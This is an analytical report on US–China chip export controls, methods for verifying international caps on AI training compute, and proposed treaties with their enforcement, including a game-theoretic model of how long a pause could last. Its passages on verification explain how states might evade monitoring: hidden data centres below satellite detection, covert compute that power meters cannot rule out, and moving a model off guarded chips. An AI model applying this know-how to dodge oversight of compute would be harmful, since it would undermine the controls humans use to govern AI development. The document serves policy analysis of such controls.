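China kept the April licensing system. On 23 September 2026 Bessent announced an extension of the truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027 (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). In November China extended its suspension of the October rules to the same date (Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026).

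The day after the November chip rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. But VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that a week later the ministry extended the suspension of its gallium and germanium export ban to 27 January. The next day, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. Each government is holding back its strongest measures and renewing its concessions two months at a time.

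Rare earths gave China a way to hurt the United States quickly, and China used it to get some American controls lifted or suspended. But the United States can eventually build mines and refineries, probably sooner than China can replace ASML.

### Does denial help or hurt?

Supporters argue that controls slow China's AI development and give Washington something valuable to offer in exchange for a verified agreement. Opponents, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that the controls protect Chinese chipmakers from American competition. Trump seems to see both sides. He told reporters in November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips", but added that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves".

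Epoch AI's figures support the claim that controls have gained time. So does the black market, where Chinese buyers have paid up to twice the normal price for smuggled servers. But the extra time helps produce an agreement only if someone uses it to negotiate one, and neither government has offered to trade chips for limits on AI.

It is harder to show that controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency. Beijing set up a large state fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules. But after 2022, companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which had preferred Nvidia, had reason to help Huawei improve. Selling chips to China again did not undo this. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of the country's total compute, 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Beijing held back the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which would have added more than a fifth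 to that total. Having given up so much compute to protect its own industry, Beijing is unlikely to let a later offer of chips make it dependent again.

The American advantage may last longer in chipmaking machines and memory than in finished chips. In December 2025, reporters described a prototype machine in Shenzhen that could produce extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light but had not yet made a working chip. Chinese officials reportedly hoped it would make chips by 2028. If they succeed, Washington will have less to offer in the 2030s than it does now.

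Chinese officials describe the controls as containment, and they complained about them at the Geneva talks in 2024. But Xi received Trump warmly three days after the November rule, and the Chinese account of their meeting did not mention chips (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). So the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. Nobody has proposed a cap to Beijing, so it is unknown whether the controls would stop China from accepting one.

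### Chips as a reward

In the earlier example of a large prize for cheating, the threat of losing trade worth 2 a year halved the required yearly chance of detection, from 75% to 37.5%. Supplying China with chips worth 2 a year for as long as it complied would have the same effect. But more chips would make cheating more productive. If they raised the gain from a year of cheating by 3, the required chance would rise back to about 56%, and if they raised it by 6, the chips would not lower the required chance at all.

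China would also have to believe that its own conduct determined whether the chips arrived. So far, changes to the controls have not depended on how China was developing AI. Washington relaxed them in 2025 after industry lobbying and Chinese pressure over magnets. It tightened them in November 2026 amid a scandal that had briefly forced Huang to resign and drawn attention to Megaspeed. An AI Overwatch Act without a waiver would make relief even harder to promise, because the president could not lift the ban alone.

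American officials would also have to give up the aim of using chip controls to preserve their country's lead. A government that values its lead as much as Bessent does has a reason to withhold chips no matter how well its rival behaves. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar partly because Washington had tied a new treaty to that single demand. Chip controls could work in a similar way if Washington named the conduct it wanted and said which restriction it would lift in return.

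Rented computing power might be a safer reward than exported chips, because a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer the same day it breaches an agreement, whereas a chip in Shenzhen keeps working for years afterwards. Officials already decide on licences for such rentals case by case, so they could attach conditions. China would probably accept only a modest amount, because it would not want its laboratories to depend on a service that Washington could switch off. But it could make its rare-earth licences conditional in the same way, so that each side could withdraw its concession about as fast as the other.

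## Methods for verifying limits on AI development

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody in either country may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the outside estimate for GPT-4. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. To reach the cap in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), a laboratory would need

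10²⁶ / (990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, inspectors checking limits on AI development have to keep monitored chips within the rules, bring new chips under monitoring and find undeclared chips.

Inspectors would also have to verify compliance without learning much else. A data centre holds models, training methods and customers' data that a rival would like to copy, so inspections could expose too much, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Much of the research is therefore on ways to prove one fact about a computation while keeping the rest secret. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

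### Counting chips and hours

The simplest method needs no new technology. Each government declares its data centres and the number of AI chips in each. Inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras that would record anyone removing chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could begin immediately if governments allowed access.

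Counting a site's chips shows how much computing it could do, but not what the chips were used for. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend "compute accounting", in which the operator records what each chip does and inspectors check the records until the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

The example cap equals about 70 million hours of work by one H100. A data centre with 50,000 H100s has 438 million chip-hours a year, so its operator would have to account for at least 84% of them. With a cap of 10²⁵ operations, that share would rise to more than 98%. Verifiers also have to combine the accounts from different sites, because several data centres can share one training run.

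Inspectors then need a way to check the register. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies. In principle each layer could verify compliance alone, so an agreement could survive the failure of one or two. According to the paper, states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The paper draws on 18 expert interviews and has not had formal peer review.

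### Power meters

When a data centre trains an AI model, its chips calculate for a fraction of a second and then exchange results, so its power use rises and falls about once a second. Answering users' questions doesn't produce this regular pattern. An inspector could look for the pattern with a meter on the incoming power cable, without touching a chip or seeing any code.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari pointed out that no published study had measured how often detecting AI training from a data centre's power use would raise false alarms. Kimpson, Baker and Graham supplied an estimate in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026). In their simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations. At that rate, a compliant data centre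 would set off about three false alarms over the 288 observations in a day, so inspectors would have to look for repeated alarms. The researchers had no measurements from a real AI data centre, and other computing work with a similar pattern of power use could also trigger the alarm.

A power meter is a poor measure of how much computing took place, because the energy used per operation varies widely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) took measurements on Nvidia A100 chips and calculated that, in the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work as large as the machine's entire declared capacity.

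With further restrictions, and if inspectors could re-run the declared work, that upper limit fell to about 6% at best. For the data centre with 50,000 H100s, 6% of a year's capacity is about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just under the example cap but nine times a cap of 10²⁵. Inspectors could not assume that a cheat would manage less than this, although it might.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data that passes along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a tap on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The tap computes a hash of everything that goes in or out. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes, and nobody can practically reconstruct the data from the code.

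The inspectors receive only hashes of the host's records, and the host can watch the link that carries them to confirm that nothing else is leaving. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes, and the host must send the matching records to a secure facility, which checks them without showing them to the inspectors. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰).

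Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. So far the device exists only as a design, which assumes that inspectors have made sure all traffic passes through it.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using the network that connects chips to prevent large training runs as well as detect them. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's text answers contain very little. Inspectors could allow groups of, say, 128 chips to communicate quickly among themselves but give each group only a slow connection to everything else. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would probably need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

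### Re-running a sample

A laboratory usually saves copies of a model at intervals during training. To check a declared run, inspectors could pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training from the first and see whether it produces the second. They would need to repeat only a small part of the run, chosen at random so that the laboratory could not predict which part they would check.

The inspectors would need the laboratory's code and data to do this, and no company would hand those to a rival government. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. The laboratory would send its code and data there, and the centre would release only a verdict on compliance. Scher and Thiergart call computing equipment that both sides trust "a tall order". The two governments would have to agree on who makes the chips, where the centre stands and who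 may enter it. The same calculation can also give slightly different results each time, so inspectors need a rule for how much difference to tolerate.

New START's inspectors counted warheads by counting the covered cones that held them, without seeing the warheads themselves. A neutral data centre would work in roughly the same way, allowing AI models to be checked without being revealed. But the inspectors could easily understand cones and tape measures, whereas few officials could judge for themselves whether a data centre was leaking secrets.

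### Security inside the chip

A chip could also record its own activity. The best-known proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), places a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case. This "guarantee processor" monitors the chip and can confirm that it followed an agreed rule. Some versions could also block forbidden work.

Each government would worry that the other had a hidden way to spy on its chips or switch them off, as China already worries about location tracking. Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider several remedies in *Part III* of a series on flexHEG. The two sides could examine an existing design together, or develop a new one and justify every choice to each other. They could also each supply a guarantee processor for the same device. The device would lock if the two processors gave different answers, so neither side would have to trust the other's.

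Even with a trusted design, someone could alter the devices during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest permanent observers in the factories and detailed imaging of a random sample. If 1,000 devices had been altered, inspectors who examined one in every 1,000 of all devices would have a 63% chance of catching at least one altered device. The AI chip itself is harder to check. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

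On-chip metering would also take years to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years to deploy it widely enough. If they began in January 2027, it would come into widespread use between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then China may depend less on foreign chipmaking tools, and suppliers outside China would have less power to impose a common design. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would also keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

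### How ready the methods are

The estimates below assume that governments cooperate and pay for the work.

| Method | What it could show | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, inspectors and cameras | How many chips a declared site has | Now, with access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Whistleblower programmes | Undeclared sites or work | Now, but with unclear effectiveness (Baker and colleagues) |
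| Power meters | Roughly how much a site is computing, and perhaps whether it is training | Now for coarse checks (Ansari) |
| Network taps and other devices outside the chip | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Perhaps several months to design, build and install (Harack and colleagues) |
| Re-running work in a trusted data centre | Whether the declared work really ran | After years of research (Scher and Thiergart) |
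| Metering inside the chip | How many operations the chip performed | 18 months to four years, then four more to spread (Ansari) |

Ansari observes that the methods a treaty would need most are also the least mature. Some of the shorter estimates of development time look too optimistic so far. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

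Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written after July 2026, describes small pilots. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system on a single rack of Nvidia H200s that combines network taps with re-running computations. Lucid Computing, a startup, is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team is trying to defeat Lucid's equipment. That team controls the test plan and will publish both failures and successes. The paper is the developers' own account and includes no results. A method that works on one rack would also need to work on the tens of thousands of chips in a large training run.

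### Bringing new chips under monitoring

Monitoring new chips is easier because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten would have inspectors follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and would forbid transfers anywhere else. A factory whose output could not be tracked would have to stop production. They expect this to work today because nobody could build a secret factory for the most advanced chips.

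That conclusion concerns what is technically possible. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine sovereignty, commercial objections or how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement. Inspectors would have to enter SMIC's factories in China, which exist partly to escape foreign control, and TSMC's in Taiwan, whose government Beijing does not recognise. Inspections in Taiwan have a precedent, since the IAEA has long applied safeguards there even though Taiwan is not a member of the agency.

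### Finding undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten found that eight published proposals focused mostly on chips already under monitoring. But a state that wanted to break a cap on AI development would have little reason to use those chips, and would instead use ones it had never declared.

Sales records are the best place to start, because investigators can compare the number of chips made with the number declared or destroyed.

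Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify.

Knowing who owns AI chips does not show where they are. Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million, though it was looking only for large sites it could confirm from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. If these were all H100s and one country controlled them, it could carry out 34 training runs at the example cap at the same time, but they are probably spread among many owners.

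Satellites can find a large data centre by its size, its power lines and the heat it gives off. One H100 AI chip uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, according to the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). With its server and cooling, each chip needs about a kilowatt, so a site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts. Such a site typically has cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for such a small building.

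Below that size, a data centre starts to look like other buildings. At 1 MW, its cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. In a 2025 test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite pictures found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW. This was a single study using public pictures, and intelligence agencies may do better. These results also apply only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

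The next table repeats the calculation from the start of this section for lower caps. Published proposals would ban training runs above caps ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

| Cap on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Power | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 | 29 MW | Probably |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 | 3 MW | Doubtful |
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 0.3 MW | Very unlikely |

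Negotiators who chose the top row would have to lower the cap over time, as better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a dangerous model. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a cap of 10²⁶ would have to drop to about 10²⁵ after two years and 10²⁴ after four. Inspectors would then have to search far more buildings, because smaller data centres could exceed the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

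A lower cap hampers the other two tasks less. An inspector who is already watching a chip can apply a stricter rule to it, and chip factories remain large and few. If the parties tracked every new chip, they would have to find only the undeclared chips made before the agreement began. Those chips would break down over time, but better algorithms would let their owners do more with them.

### Whistleblowers

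Someone who works in a secret data centre can reveal it, however small it is. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find covert projects. He suggests anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

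Relying on engineers to speak to foreign inspectors would probably work better in the United States than in China, where they could face long prison sentences for doing so. Defectors can still expose secret programmes in closed states, as they did with Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes, but this can take too long. Vladimir Pasechnik left the Soviet biological programme more than 15 years after the Soviet Union joined in drafting the treaty it was violating, and violations of an AI agreement would need to be discovered much sooner.

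Whistleblowing also becomes less likely as projects shrink. If each member of a secret project had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 78% for a project with 300 staff but less than 10% for one with 20. The smaller sites that satellites miss would therefore also have fewer people who might report them. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as separate layers, but all three could fail together if a government kept a small, loyal team under close watch.

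### Rules on research

A cap on compute leaves researchers free to find better algorithms, so the cap would have to keep falling. An agreement could slow algorithmic progress by restricting the research itself, but that would be harder to verify than the cap. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to reliably find all clusters of that size.

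Many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so researchers would eventually want to test them on a big cluster, where inspectors could review the training code for methods that were new since the agreement. Probably only tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Scher guesses that a credible legal ban would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

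Scher's 28 possible methods include automated code reviews and permanent auditors, like the inspectors that the American nuclear regulator keeps at every nuclear power plant. Others are more intrusive, such as monitoring software on researchers' computers, international search warrants and lie detectors. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression. A government that already monitors its scientists might accept these methods more easily than a liberal one, but foreigners would have less reason to trust what it reported.

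AI systems that can do research would make verification even harder, because a secret project would then need chips but few human experts, and so would have fewer potential whistleblowers.

### Military AI

Rules on AI in weapons are the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rate their verifiability as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Drones are harder to monitor than data centres because they move, and their software may be among an army's most closely guarded secrets.

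Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear verification relied on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could use neutron detectors to tell a permitted SS-25 missile from a banned SS-20, and experts on both sides could agree on how to interpret the reading. No similar measurement can yet show what an AI model will do in battle. Researchers are learning to interpret models' inner workings, but their methods do not produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even a perfect test would describe only the software installed at the time.

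The compute cap would be easier to apply to armed forces, because a military training run needs the same chips and power as a civilian one. But exempting military data centres would let a government move a forbidden run into one, while including them would require foreign inspectors to enter some of the most secret buildings in the country. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments keep AI facilities away from other sensitive sites, so that a later inspection would expose less. A government could do that now, before agreeing to any inspections, when it chooses where to build its next data centre.

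## Proposed AI treaties and what would enforce them

Published proposals for AI treaties differ on how the United States or China should respond if it discovers a forbidden training run in the other country. Possible responses include bombing the data centre, switching off the violator's chips and resuming its own AI development. Most of the proposals aim to delay superintelligence, and neither government has adopted any of them.

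### A ban backed by force

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The ban could last for decades, until researchers knew how to control such systems.

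An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. A state that suspected another of cheating would first ask that state for an explanation. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer did not settle the matter, the Council could order a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours.

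If the Council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They should be a last resort and stop once the threat is gone. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions.

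On paper, the steps up to an inspection take about a week, whereas snapback in the Iran deal took more than two months. But an inspection needs the Council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The draft does, however, let any party with "credible evidence" take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council, which would review them afterwards. If either country cheated and blocked the Council, the strongest remaining penalty would be an attack by the other.

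The drafters cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025 as precedents. Both countries were far weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia could start a nuclear war, whatever the two governments had promised about reprisals. The drafters argue that an explicit threat deters better than a vague one, and that leaders who understood the danger would accept limited strikes.

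The treaty has a weakness, which its drafters discuss. It would leave existing chips running, so a state that openly abandoned it could start a large training run quickly. If the parties dismantled the chips and chip factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The drafters kept the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

### Data centres as hostages

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". Under its proposal, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040 (Gan, 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*). During the pause, each side declares its compute, trains models only in audited data centres and makes its research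 transparent.

*A short summary of AI 2040* proposes a temporary pause because a permanent one would probably collapse. A longer pause would also give secret projects more time to succeed. MIRI's drafters accept those risks because they doubt that a few years would be enough to make superintelligence safe.

The main penalty in Plan A is "mutually assured compute destruction". As Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and China's data centres would be in Canada. The US chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China. If one side broke the deal, the other could disable or destroy its compute. Kokotajlo's interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that using third countries is meant to avoid setting off a world war.

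A kill switch would be much faster than sanctions and less dangerous than bombing a rival's territory. But a government that used it would probably lose its own data centres in return, so it might hesitate to use it over a small or doubtful violation. Snapback, which was also all-or-nothing, had the same drawback.

Forethought's main objection is that chips would pile up during the slowdown and, if the deal collapsed, could drive AI progress much faster than a race today would. This would add little danger if extinction were already 99% likely without the plan. But if it were only 10% likely, because a shortage of compute would have kept progress gradual, the plan could make things much worse. Destroying the chips when the deal broke down would solve this problem, but only if it worked.

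Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable data centres could make a crisis more dangerous. A government that feared losing its compute might strike first, seize the other side's data centres or destroy them because of a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because submarines can survive a first strike, so neither side has to decide in a hurry.

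Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan covers monitoring and destroying compute but not how the two governments would make decisions together. For example, American assessors might consider a new model safe and Chinese assessors might disagree. If talks failed, China could only accept the model or threaten to destroy the data centres.

### Chips that block forbidden work

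*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues that penalties could come too late if a violation led to a catastrophe. It proposes making violations impossible instead, using the guarantee processors described in the previous section. A processor could stop a training run when it reached the agreed cap, or pause it until the model had passed a safety test. The processor would disable itself if someone tampered with it. Changing the rules would require a quorum of the parties, so no government could do it alone.

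If this worked, no government would have to decide whether to punish a forbidden training run. The scheme would still need a penalty for tampering, and Aarne and Petrie assume that states could deter detectable tampering by threatening retaliation. They point out that a cheat would have to compromise many chips to exceed a training cap, but perhaps only one to get a powerful model out of the protected system. The cheat could then run that model on older chips without a guarantee processor.

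A quorum could also cause deadlock. If the cap had to fall as algorithms improved, a state that benefited from the old cap could refuse to update it. Aarne and Petrie discuss rules that expire after a set time and revert to a baseline. The two governments would then have to agree on a baseline that both could accept during a long dispute.

### Sabotage without a treaty

Governments could also threaten sabotage without signing an agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which the Center for AI Safety summarises. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project. It might begin by secretly corrupting a training run and, if that failed, attack the data centre. The threat is meant to deter both states from trying.

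The best-known case suggests that such sabotage delays a determined state but may not stop it. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by the time of the 2015 nuclear deal.

The Longterm Wiki lists objections to deterrence by sabotage from researchers at MIRI, RAND and IAPS. A state may not be able to see what a rival is training or know which project would justify an attack, and the attack could escalate. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim responds afterwards, whereas a saboteur has to act on incomplete evidence before the rival succeeds.

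Supporters reply that governments would behave this way anyway, and that the threat of sabotage could lead them to cooperate on verification. If so, both sides would benefit from agreeing on which projects were too dangerous and how to inspect them. Sabotage would then be a way to enforce a treaty rather than a replacement for one.

### Other countries

A pause by the United States and China would not be enough if other countries kept developing AI. MIRI estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next country might take a couple of years.

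The draft treaty would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. Members would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The United States and China could also use sanctions against reluctant states, and the rules on Protective Actions apply to non-members. The ban on chip sales resembles the ozone treaty's trade ban and could be just as credible, because few companies make the equipment. But the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would lose sales, and might want a fund like the ozone treaty's in return.

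Plan A begins with the United States and China, then adds countries with large AI programmes or important parts of the chip supply chain, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). It has no single global regulator. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes joint American and Chinese audits of chip makers, including those in countries that depend on the two powers. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also spread power over AI across more companies and countries. This gives others a reason to join.

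Friedman objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places rather than as countries with their own interests. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, so China could easily reach the American data centres there. That is useful for the plan but risky for Mongolia, which might refuse, demand a lot in return or later threaten to close the sites.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest giving states subsidised access to advanced models if they agree not to develop their own. Countries outside the two main blocs could trust chips whose security came partly from each bloc, as long as the blocs did not collude. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang focus on keeping dangerous capabilities away from hostile groups by tightening control of chips and models.

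### How long a pause could last

Every response depends on finding the violation in time. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how much time two rivals would have during a pause like the one in Plan A.

In the model, the leading country starts six months ahead of the follower. If the follower secretly resumes development, it advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, a period Gan calls the response window. It opens when the secret work starts, so the leader has to detect the advance and restart development before the window closes.

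The window shrinks because both countries keep installing chips while they pause. In the example, compute doubles every six months, and four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. After 24 months of full compliance, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months, even though the gap between the two countries' models had not changed.

Gan then works out how much monitoring would deter the follower. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over AI is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

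| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the leader discovers the secret advance in time, it restarts, and the follower gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Let q be the chance of this. Cheating does not pay if

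q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This requires q to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. If inspectors uncover secret advances at an average rate of m a month and the window lasts w months, then q = 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching 32% requires m to be at least 0.383/w, so the countries have to monitor more intensively when the window is shorter.

Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. Neither will pay more than 1.5, the amount it gains when both pause instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0).

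| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Below the limit of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, monitoring strict enough to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth, and the agreement can then fail even if nobody has cheated.

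The next table shows how the date moves when one assumption changes.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| The injured country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
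| The follower's time to answer a cheating leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

The pause in the example is due to last 36 months. The calculation stops at month 31.8 because a country that started cheating after that could not catch up before the pause ended. Matched safety research makes cooperation safer, and so more valuable to both countries.

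A follower with the leader's compute would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This is a problem for proposals to reward China with chips, since the chips would shorten the time it needs to catch up. But an agreement between such close rivals could at least start if monitoring cost half as much.

Limiting the supply of new chips would also help, because the window shrinks only as compute grows. Koopmanschap and Barten list caps on chip production among the draft treaty's measures. Such caps would leave fewer chips available for AI development if the agreement collapsed.

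### How far to trust the numbers

The dates are only illustrative. Gan took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's own judgements, so the model is not an independent test of Plan A. Gan invented the values for survival and control and says that no evidence guides them.

Gan's model also counts only the resources that monitoring uses. It leaves out the harm that transparency can do to a state's security, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. With the other numbers unchanged, the pause could not start if monitoring cost 47 × m instead of 27 × m. There would therefore be no agreement if each government thought that exposing its secrets did about three-quarters as much harm as the inspections cost.

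Deterrence in the model is also fairly weak. A 32% chance of timely detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that success rate to 10% would cost each country about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what it would be willing to pay. Inspectors in the model also never raise false alarms.

Gan may overstate the danger by treating a country as having lost its position once its rival overtakes it. Even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out the full 36 months, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6. The breakout would be decisive only if the follower could exploit its temporary lead before then.

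### Would anyone carry out the punishment?

A sceptic could say that no punishment is credible against a nuclear power. North Korea discouraged an attack even before it had nuclear weapons, and China could retaliate with far more damage. Sanctions on China would hurt the countries that imposed them, and China or the United States could veto UN measures against itself.

One reply to doubts about enforcement is that the injured country can punish a cheat by resuming its own development, without attacking anyone or asking the Security Council. In the first section, enforcement was doubtful because the injured party might prefer to repair the agreement rather than punish the cheat. In Gan's model, a cheat cannot stop once it has started, so the injured country can only wait, for a payoff of 0.6, or race, for a payoff of 1.0. It therefore has a selfish reason to resume development, and the cheat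 should expect it to.

Washington has responded to Moscow in this way before without risking a war, when it exceeded a SALT II ceiling in 1986 and when it withheld New START data in 2023.

But resuming development works as a threat only if the country that was cheated would rather race than wait. Gan also tried the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At those odds, the leader would keep waiting even after it caught the follower cheating, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement could hold only from then until month 10.4.

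Cooperation would still break down if a race were less dangerous. If a race had a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart it would be credible immediately, but avoiding it would be worth much less. At the original monitoring cost, cooperation would end at month 0.1.

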